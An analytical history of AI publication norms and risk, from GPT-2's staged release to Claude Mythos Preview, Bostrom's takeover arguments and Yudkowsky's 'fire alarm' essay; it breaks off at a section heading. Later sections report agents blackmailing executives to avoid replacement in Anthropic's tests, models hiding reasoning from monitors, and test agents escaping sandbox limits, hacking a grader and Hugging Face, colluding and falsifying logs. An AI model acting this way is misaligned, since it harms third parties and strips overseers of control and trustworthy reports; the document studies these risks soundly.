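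Synthetic text supports this conclusion. A convincing fake article exploits readers' trust, a weakness that no software update can fix. The best defense available in 2019 was detection software, which was unreliable and which each platform would have had to adopt separately.

The security analogy could also be used to defend publishing a model regardless of its dangers. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI by arguing that language models were not dangerous. When his team published its own model, he argued that such models were dangerous and that defenders therefore needed access to them.

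### What researchers were willing to withhold

A survey conducted during the staged release shows that AI researchers were less hostile to restraint than the reaction to GPT-2 suggests. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues wrote to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 replied. Of these, 59 percent supported "pre-publication review" for work with some chance of causing harm (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021).

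The answers also depended on what researchers would have to share. Eighty-four percent of respondents thought researchers must always give a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 percent thought they must always share the trained model. OpenAI's February decision to describe its methods but withhold the larger models was therefore consistent with what most respondents considered obligatory. The other 78 percent might still have wanted GPT-2's weights, since the question was about an obligation in every case. Only 17 percent of those surveyed responded, and people who cared about governance may have been more likely to do so.

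OpenAI shared its experience with the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, universities and civil-society groups that began work on publication norms in 2019. In 2021 the Partnership published six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and to discuss its possible harms routinely. It asked heads of laboratories to review those harms early in a project and to praise people who point them out. It asked conferences and journals to consider harms in ordinary peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers.

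Most of these recommendations would influence papers before publication. They suited a field whose main product was the conference paper, and a conference's main sanction is to reject a paper. But by 2021 OpenAI was selling access to its best model, and a rejected paper would have made little difference to its customers.

### Access without the weights

OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights. Instead, in June 2020 it opened a commercial service that let customers send text over the internet to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive a continuation. OpenAI said that sales would help pay for research, that few customers could run such a large model themselves, and that it could respond to misuse more easily this way.

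Shevlane named this kind of arrangement structured access in a 2022 paper. The developer lets people use a model through a controlled service without releasing the weights. It can then permit harmless uses while blocking dangerous ones, cut off a customer who breaks the rules, and change those rules as it learns more, none of which is possible once people have downloaded the model. A service let OpenAI reverse its decisions, while staged release had only let it delay each irreversible step.

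Structured access has drawbacks. Outside scientists cannot examine a model's inner workings through a service that returns only text, and they have to trust the company's account of how customers use it. The approach also suits companies' commercial interests so well that safety alone cannot explain its popularity. A simple service makes misuse easier for people without technical skill. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues warned that somebody would eventually build an easy public interface for producing synthetic text, which they called a substantial threat. Their company, OpenAI, built one within a year, with controls on who could use it and how.

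In February 2023 Meta tried a compromise, offering the weights of its language model LLaMA, in sizes up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and from then on anyone could copy them. OpenAI had shared GPT-2 with partners without such a leak, but it had only four and negotiated with each. Meta dropped the restriction in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

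By 2023, the premise that developers could limit access to a model's abilities by controlling publication was only partly true. A company could restrict its own model as long as it kept the weights, but another company might release a similar one. OpenAI's staged release in 2019 had needed the cooperation of a few laboratories and some students. Four years later, a single large company could defeat such an effort by releasing its own model.

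### The forecasts five years on

Clark's essay reviews the misuses that OpenAI listed in February 2019. He finds that all of them happened, but mostly with much better models released much later. He also thinks they had so far mattered less than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use by 2024 was low-grade text that people publish to make money from web traffic, which OpenAI had not listed.

He blames the error partly on how he and his colleagues imagined misuse. They had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the model, but few organizations have OpenAI's skills and resources. Much of the misuse came when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy to use. Solaiman and colleagues had foreseen that an easy interface would matter but could not tell when one would appear.

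AI-written disinformation is no longer hypothetical. *Generative propaganda* (2025), by Morgan Wack and colleagues, examines a website with ties to Russia that began using OpenAI's models to write its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people who read them in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study does not show how many readers the site persuaded in practice. The case is close to what OpenAI described in 2019, a tool that makes propaganda cheaper, but it came more than four years after the announcement. OpenAI was right about the kind of harm but wrong about how soon it would come, because GPT-2 itself was too weak to cause much of it.

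Clark also reconsiders whether withholding GPT-2 could have worked. He cites an estimate that the model cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculates that the same job cost about $250 five years later because computers and training methods had both improved. At that rate, the cost halves roughly every eight months. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) gives a figure of about $20 for a model of the same class. Withholding a model therefore gives people a limited amount of time, which helps only if they use it to prepare. In 2019 they could do little to prepare beyond improving detectors and warning the public to distrust what it read.

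The experience made Clark warier of strict rules based on forecasts. He still supported one proposal from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they spread through society.

### The 2025 dispute over OpenAI's motives

In March 2025, OpenAI gave a new explanation of its caution over GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which distinguishes two views of how AGI will arrive. On the first, AI changes suddenly from solving toy problems to transforming the world, so developers can only practice for that moment by treating present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI wrote that it had taken this approach to GPT-2. On the second view, which OpenAI now holds, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Developers learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and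 observing the results, a policy OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

Brundage, who had left the company, publicly rejected this history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, reports that he said none of the GPT-2 decision depended on thinking that AGI would come suddenly. He said that OpenAI had "foreshadowed" iterative deployment by releasing the model in steps and sharing lessons at each one, and that many security experts had thanked the company for its care. He worried about the purpose of the new account, because if past caution looks like the product of a mistaken theory, people who raise concerns may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before a company listens. He called requiring such evidence "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

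The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The February announcement gives misuse as the reason for withholding the model and does not mention AGI or a sudden leap. Clark recalls that he and his colleagues saw in GPT-2 the successors that scaling would produce, so they were viewing AI as a series of improving systems. The staged release was an attempt to learn from each model before releasing the next.

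Two details favor OpenAI's version. In its February announcement, OpenAI connected the decision to its expectation that it would publish less as safety concerns grew, and said the field would "eventually" have to deal with publication norms. The decision was therefore partly practice for stronger models, as the 2025 post says. OpenAI also adopted the staged plan only in May, so Brundage's description fits the nine months as a whole better than it fits the first announcement. But OpenAI could practice for stronger models without expecting them to arrive suddenly, and nothing in the 2019 record shows that its caution depended on that expectation.

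OpenAI seems to have softened the wording of its post. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a version in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release the model". The current version has "outsized" and "initially didn't release", which acknowledges that the company later released the model.

Mowshowitz defends the original decision. He says that in February 2019 nobody knew what people would do with GPT-2, that critics wanted the whole model released at once, and that the worries look silly only in hindsight. He argues that iterative deployment is useful if developers also use it to work out when to stop. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that the method works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, and doubted that this would remain true of OpenAI's systems.

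### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it, as OpenAI had initially done with the full version of GPT-2. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had co-written the GPT-2 announcement.

According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. The aim was to find and fix flaws before attackers obtained a similar model, which Anthropic expected to happen soon. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model.

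The evidence was much more specific than in 2019. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to gain complete control of a machine.

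| | GPT-2, February 2019 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Fake news, impersonation, spam | Break-ins to computer systems |
| Evidence | Samples of text and a review generator | Working attacks on widely used software |
| What outsiders could check | The smallest model | Flaws that developers had since patched |
| Defense | Wary readers and weak detectors | Patches |

For flaws that still needed patches, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the details. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from it. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hashes to confirm that the company had this information in April. This partly answers the EFF's old complaint, because a developer can back up a warning without giving attackers instructions.

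The framework that Shevlane and Dafoe built for GPT-2 leads to a different conclusion for Mythos Preview. The model finds the kind of weakness for which good defenses exist, so early access for defenders makes sense, and OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure" fits this case better than it fitted GPT-2. But by May 22 Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and people could not check, report and patch them as quickly as the model found them. The usual case for openness about software flaws assumes that a patch follows within weeks, so it is weaker when thousands of flaws are waiting to be patched.

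Sceptics repeated another complaint from 2019. Gizmodo reported that the security company Aisle had found the flaws Anthropic highlighted by using small open-source models, and that the internet company Cloudflare had seen other models catch many of the same bugs. It wrote that the slow release therefore felt more like a marketing gimmick. If attackers could already do the same with free models, withholding Mythos Preview would achieve little. However, Aisle was looking for flaws that Anthropic had already announced, which are easier to find than unknown ones. The tests weaken the claim that only Mythos Preview could find these bugs, but they do not show that a small model could search the world's software for new ones and turn them into attacks.

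Anthropic widened access quickly. On June 2, it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was extending access to about 150 more organizations. A week later it released to the general public Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that block hacking and sensitive questions about biology. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 has stayed available except during a suspension in June, when the US government forced the company to withdraw its newest models. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer restrictions for those who qualify.

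OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, while Anthropic took nine weeks to offer the public a model of Mythos Preview's class. Anthropic gave up less control, however, because it kept the weights, blocked the most dangerous uses, and could tighten the rules again if the safeguards failed.

### Models that stay inside the company

In late November 2026, the question became whether some models should be released at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their employers could safely release the most powerful internal models. Some wanted to reserve such models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

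In 2019 OpenAI worried about what people would do with its model, while these employees also worry about what the models themselves will do. Developers train models partly by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Developers have also relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behavior, but Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

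Much of this evidence comes from anonymous people describing systems that outsiders cannot examine, which makes it weaker in that respect than a patched flaw in OpenBSD. Some of it is public, though. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which shows how capable these models are. Unreleased models also carried out the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, during one of OpenAI's security tests. In 2019, Hugging Face was among the companies that followed OpenAI's example by keeping models private.

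The break-in undercuts the first premise of the GPT-2 decision more seriously than LLaMA's leak did. Meta lost control of LLaMA when its weights got out, but OpenAI's models attacked another company while OpenAI still held their weights, so no rule about publication would have prevented the attack. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

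One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell products that draw on them for business, science and mathematics. OpenAI had raised a similar possibility in its 2025 post, where it said it might one day release tools that an AI had developed but not the AI itself.

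## Goal-seeking agents as the main danger: Bostrom's Superintelligence and what followed

The fear that a powerful AI system might act against people on its own is older than GPT-2. Its best-known statement is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argued that people could lose control of their future to a machine more intelligent than they are, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), called the book a readable overview of what everyone had been thinking up to 2014.

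In *Superintelligence*, the danger comes from an agent, a system that acts over many steps to pursue a goal. GPT-3 and ChatGPT did not look like agents, and by early 2023 they had made this premise seem outdated. By the summer of 2026 the premise was relevant again, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face differed from Bostrom's in several ways.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom held that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine could pursue something that people find pointless or terrible. He called this the orthogonality thesis.

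Bostrom then argued that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to seek power. Whatever its long-term goal, an agent is more likely to succeed if it keeps running, if nobody changes that goal, and if it becomes more intelligent, improves its technology and acquires resources. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his Oxford colleague Eric Drexler recalls an older example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark in about 1990 that a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible chess could have reason to turn everything within its reach into chess-playing machinery.

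A weak agent with such a plan would be unwise to reveal it, because its developers could switch it off. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book, describes a system whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and making money. Later it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it. Bostrom called this change in behavior the treacherous turn. Ordinary safety tests would be misleading, because a system that hides its plans can pass the same tests as one that has none.

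The argument also depends on how far ahead the first project is. A project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is large enough to let it dominate the world. Bostrom compared how long a lead is likely to last with the length of the "takeoff", the time a machine takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. He looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the atomic bomb and the first satellites, and found that the runner-up was between one month and five years behind the leader. If a takeoff lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before the runner-up begins, but several projects will probably go through it together if it lasts decades.

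For takeoffs of intermediate speed, Bostrom gave an example in which the takeoff lasts a year and the leading project is six months ahead. After nine months, a project's machine reaches a crossover point, where its own work starts to drive its improvement, and it becomes superintelligent three months later. The leader therefore has a superintelligent machine in month 12, while the follower, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. The lead is decisive even though both projects were in takeoff at the same time.

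The leader could then disable its rivals and form a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single decision-making body that can solve every major problem of global coordination. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny or, if the machine had been hiding its goals, the machine itself. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the argument, states Bostrom's conclusion that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an explosion in machine intelligence.

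Bostrom warned that many of his points were probably wrong, and he did not claim that such a machine was near. His argument also depends on every one of its steps holding. For example, a machine whose goal ends when it finishes a sentence has little reason to gather resources, and a machine with equally strong rivals might try to seize power and fail.

### Plans for a race with one winner

If the first project to succeed wins for good, competition between projects is dangerous in itself. Bostrom described a simple model of such a race. Each team $i$ has a capability $c_i$ and spends an amount $s_i$ on safety, which slows it down, so its performance is

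$$p_i = c_i - s_i$$

The team with the highest performance builds the first superintelligence, and the less it spent on safety, the more dangerous its machine. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that spends least on safety wins. Each team therefore has a reason to spend slightly less than the others, and this undercutting stops only when no team spends anything on safety.

This result depends heavily on how much more the winner gets than the runner-up. If the team in second place still gets a similar machine and a share of the market, it loses much less by being careful and is under less pressure to cut back on safety.

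To avoid a race, Bostrom considered a single international project with enough money and talent to finish first even if some country ran a small secret rival. He did not think this would be easy, because a country that thought it could build superintelligence alone would be tempted to try, and a member might take what it learned from the others and use it at home. Countries had built the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider together, but mostly to share the cost. He also cited the 1986 Reykjavík summit, where Ronald Reagan offered to share missile-defense technology with the Soviet Union and Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him.

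OpenAI's 2018 charter contained a company's version of the idea, a promise to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead. The promise makes most sense if one project is clearly ahead when AGI is near. Dafoe's agenda of the same year relied less on this premise, since it treated a sudden leap as only one possibility. Some plans for joint research don't need the premise either. *Advanced AI Governance* lists international research hubs among the field's concrete proposals, and countries could set one up simply to share costs and benefits.

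### Two alternatives from early 2019

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. He thought researchers had modeled advanced AI too closely on a human decision-maker. Companies were selling AI as services, such as translation, image recognition and search, and he expected them to add more until the collection could do anything a superintelligent agent could. Some of the services would develop new services. He called the result comprehensive AI services, which would not require any single machine to be generally intelligent.

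Drexler's main example was translation. A translation system takes in a sentence and returns another. It might translate better if it knew a great deal about history, chemistry and psychology, but its task would still end when it returned the sentence. Drexler also used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to argue that instrumental convergence has limits. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, it can serve a small goal with a deadline, and an agent with such a goal would only waste effort by gathering power.

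Many people thought reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its results, produced agents that want reward. Drexler argued instead that the training system uses reward as a signal to adjust a program, and that the program need not seek it.

He also thought developers could easily stop AI systems from secretly working together. He argued that collusion is fragile when the group is large, its members have different histories and objectives, one defector can spoil the plan, and members cannot see most of what the others do. Collusion would be easier among similar systems that can observe one another over many decisions.

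If Drexler was right, governments would have no single project to watch or join. Safety would depend on many ordinary engineering choices, such as how developers divide tasks, what information and resources each system gets, and whether one system checks another's work. He accepted that AI services could still help bad actors or be used to build a dangerous agent.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), published on February 11, 2019, three days before the GPT-2 announcement, described dangers that did not require a goal-seeking machine. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that analysts usually sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it to do harm. They thought this left out structural risks, in which technology changes people's incentives so that even careful and well-meaning people make dangerous choices.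 Dafoe's example of AI that finds nuclear submarines is a structural risk, because a country that feared losing its submarines might escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war would not involve a malfunction or criminal use of AI, and might not involve AI weapons.

Incentives can also cause what looks like an accident. An Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018 had detected the victim in time to brake, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing their unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that better engineering would not be enough, and that policymakers also needed rules and norms that change the incentives for everyone at once. Their argument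 did not depend on AI having goals, so a lack of goals in language models could not weaken it.

### Language models with no evident goal

GPT-3 was trained only to predict text. It stopped after producing its output, kept no memory between uses, and would continue a pacifist's speech as readily as a warlord's. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further using people's ratings of its answers, but it too responded only when prompted and then stopped. Neither model showed any sign of a lasting goal that it would need power to achieve.

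The models had also absorbed a great deal of common sense about what people want. ChatGPT could explain why a sponsor would object to electrodes in the brain. Drexler had suggested in a 2019 report that machines could learn what people approve of by reading news, fiction, law and advice columns. He reviewed the report in 2023 in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* and wrote that this had happened. He argued that a system that at least tries to serve people could consult such knowledge and reject forced brain surgery as a way of making them happy.

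In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on the forum LessWrong that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. He thought this made human values look easier to specify than Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested. Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence since before Bostrom's book, replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to act accordingly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, also took the older argument seriously and in 2023 published an essay on how AI systems could go rogue.

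Bostrom's own example supports Yudkowsky on this point, because the machine hides its plan for the electrodes, which it would do only if it knew the sponsor would object. A model's common sense is therefore good evidence that it understands people but much weaker evidence about what it will do.

Drexler agreed that language models lack goals, but he called their effect on the agent question "far from reassuring". A model that can imitate almost any character can imitate a power-hungry one, and the right prompt could make it propose plans for world conquest. He conceded that he had expected specialized systems, whereas one language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. This suggested that developers could build general agents more directly than he had thought, and he now considered it likely that they would.

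As of March 2023, events had weakened the premise that the most general AI systems would be agents. Bostrom's claims about how a very capable agent would behave remained untested, because nobody had built one.

### Training models to finish tasks

Developers then began to build goal-seeking agents out of language models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task that may take many steps, such as repairing a program, and a grader scores the result. Training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The model still produces one token after another, but training now favors tokens that lead to completing the task. Drexler had argued in 2019 that general agents would offer "no compelling value" over services. AI companies evidently disagreed, and by 2025 their models were using email, programming tools and other software on behalf of customers.

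Reward hacking is when a model cheats to earn a high score. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program from about a decade earlier that was supposed to win a boat race but instead learned to collect the same targets repeatedly without finishing. Current models cheat in more complicated ways. While training one model in 2026, OpenAI asked agents to recreate a piece of software, and one broke into the testing system, copied the original and received a high reward.

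OpenAI also describes models that reason explicitly about how a grader works in order to score better, which it calls metagaming. Drexler was right that training does not have to produce a program that seeks reward, but it sometimes produces one that tries hard to get a passing score, which counts against the more comforting reading of his point.

### Anthropic's blackmail tests

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether 16 language models from several developers would act against the organizations using them, and described the experiments in *Agentic misalignment*. Each model played Alex, an agent that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. In the best-known scenario, Alex's instructions were to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was adopting a more global strategy, that an executive planned to replace Alex that afternoon with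 a system that shared the new strategy, and that the executive was having an affair.

Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times with each model and counted how often it threatened to reveal the affair. The results included:

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 percent |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 percent |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 percent |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 percent |
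| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 percent |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 percent |
| GPT-4o | 15 percent |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 percent |

A small addition to the prompt raised Llama's rate to 12 percent. In a separate scenario, some models leaked a military contractor's secret blueprints to a competitor. The models often wrote in their reasoning that what they were about to do was unethical, and explicit orders not to do such things often failed to stop them.

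The researchers had deliberately removed the alternatives. The emails implied that honest persuasion had already failed and that nobody could reach the rest of the board in time. Anthropic wrote that models preferred ethical means when they had any, and that it knew of no such case in real use. The percentages therefore show what models do in an artificial story when other options are closed off, and are little guide to how often an ordinary office agent would act against its employer. Even if the models suspected that the story was artificial, this does not account for their behavior, because in a further experiment Claude misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test.

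Anthropic also varied the two pressures on the model, a threat of replacement and a conflict over goals. The model did no harm when it faced neither, but either one alone was enough to produce harmful behavior. The conflict over goals fits Bostrom's argument well, since the agent protects itself or betrays the company to serve its goal.

The runs with only a threat of replacement fit Bostrom's argument less well. In those runs the model had no special goal, and its replacement was a better version with the same priorities. Bostrom had noted that an agent may be indifferent to its own end if its successor will pursue the same goal. A model that still resorts to blackmail may be imitating threatened characters from stories in its training data, which is closer to the danger Drexler described in 2023. Developers might need a different remedy for that, though the harm to the victim would be the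 same.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents did serious harm to a real company. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI used weaker safeguards than in its products to find out what the models could do. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways around both restrictions.

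OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board, leaving more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

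The trouble began with tasks that could not be done. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. OpenAI found that these 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read a description of the test and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag. They spent days looking for a way to fool it, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the agents' efforts did not improve their scores.

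The agents divided up the work. One, which Wijk and colleagues call a key coordinator, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others, and recruiters pressured agents that hesitated.

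Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or wrong, but joined anyway. When the attack started, 533 agents had been on the board for some hours, and more than 90 percent of them took part. At least one agent refused. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a version of the findings on LessWrong, quotes that agent calling the others' actions malicious, and a reader there asked for the agent's name so that people could honor it.

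The agents ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion three days later. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a group of research computers. OpenAI investigated after a security alert on July 19 and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) stresses that the company did not know about the breach for a week.

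The evidence is unusually good for an event inside an AI company, since the investigators read the board and about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning. But they had only six days on site, so they relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. The investigators stand by their conclusions but admit they considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

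### How far the break-in fits Bostrom's picture

The clearest match is instrumental convergence. OpenAI writes that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, passwords and information that might be useful to the group later. Nobody had trained them to seek control of Hugging Face's servers. They sought control of other computers because it looked useful for passing a test, much as Minsky's machine would acquire hardware to play chess.

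This is a problem for Drexler's argument about small goals. Each agent had one bounded task, and attacking another company was a waste of effort, as he would have predicted. The agents attacked anyway because they were wrong about the grader and training had made them very persistent. A bounded goal limits what an agent gains from seeking power, but does not stop the agent from seeking power if it misjudges that gain.

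His analysis of collusion held up better than his confidence that developers could prevent it. The group's large size should have made cooperation harder. But most of the agents were copies of one model, they could read one another's messages, and a single refusal did not spoil the plan, all of which he expected to make collusion easier.

The agents' concealment matches Bostrom's story only in part. They worked hard on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records investigators examined contained false entries, all of them small tests. The agents were trying to fool the automatic grader, and Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the full report that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They did not behave well for months and then strike, as an AI does in the treacherous turn, and they left a long written trail. OpenAI therefore had a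 warning while it could still shut them down, which Bostrom's story does not allow for.

Bostrom's argument centers on one machine with one lasting goal, whereas the Hugging Face attack involved many agents, some of which ignored requests to pause and blocked one another's work. The agents mainly sought a passing grade, and the attack shrank when many of their runs ended on July 12. Their willingness to sacrifice their own scores for the group does not fit an agent that cares only about its own reward, and researchers do not yet know how such behavior would develop in stronger models.

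No project gained a decisive strategic advantage from the incident, and the ability to do such things was not confined to one company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to become as capable soon. As of December 2026, several companies have powerful agents and none dominates the world. Events have so far neither confirmed nor refuted Bostrom's picture of a race with one winner, because his claim concerns a takeoff to superintelligence that has not happened.

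The investigators do not consider the incident harmless. Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, had expected to find a few agents stealing answers. She now thinks that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that by about the end of February 2027 agents will be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, which could then recruit newer models. Her percentage is a judgment, not a measurement, and a commenter asked how AI could seize real power so soon. It is hard to dismiss her narrower point that these agents made little effort to hide from people, and she thinks they could easily have done so if people had been grading them.

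Zwetsloot and Dafoe's approach involves examining OpenAI as well as its agents. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using an earlier message board and getting onto the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not realize what this meant. They had the affected software rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had a new board. As in the Uber crash, the organization had a warning and failed to act on it, though OpenAI's account does not establish that competition was the reason.

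Bostrom's proposals were meant to help a careful project finish first or to prevent a race. They offer little help with an incident like this one, which happened inside a leading company during tests meant to show what safeguards its models needed. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst. One reader on LessWrong went further, suggesting that after a serious incident the law should force companies to give investigators the kind of access American officials have after a plane crash. The same reader objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

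## The belief that the public would notice late

In Bostrom's story, the machine hides its plans until nobody can stop it, so the public never gets a chance to object. Many people who worried about AI in the 2010s doubted that the public would object even if it had the chance. They expected voters and governments to ignore advanced AI until very late, so drafting laws and explaining the danger to outsiders seemed like poor uses of time. Others in the same small field expected attention much sooner. The year after ChatGPT's release was an early test of both expectations.

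### The fire alarm argument

The best-known argument that the public would notice late is Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It starts from a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm and watches the others, who are doing the same.

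A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else hears it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thought an alarm was weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and he could not recall one that had turned out to mean a real fire.

He argued that AGI would produce warning signs but no clear alarm, because people could always dispute the signs. When a machine does something impressive, observers conclude partly that machines have improved and partly that the task was easier than they thought. Some people had expected a chess champion to need something close to general intelligence, and when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess did not require it. Two years after the essay, machines succeeded at the Winograd schemas, and people again mostly concluded that the task was easier than they had thought.

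Experts would not settle the matter either. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, one tentatively named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and another a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas. The second prediction was right, but only by about a year. Yudkowsky complained that people who confidently placed AGI decades away had so little to say about the next two years.

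"So there isn't going to be a fire alarm. Period," he concluded. He meant only that ten, five or two years before AGI, there would be no sign that everybody accepted as proof it was close. He also predicted that any general panic would come by coincidence, "set off by a Hollywood movie, and focused on relatively trivial dangers". He doubted that a warning would make institutions competent, since a government that mishandles a distant danger will probably mishandle a near one too. Towards the end he allowed that the future might surprise him.

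He advised starting work on AI safety at once, because anyone who waited for an agreed signal would wait until it was too late. That advice doesn't depend on the public noticing late, but a reader who accepted the whole essay had little reason to prepare for a year in which politicians would suddenly ask what to do.

### Those who expected attention sooner

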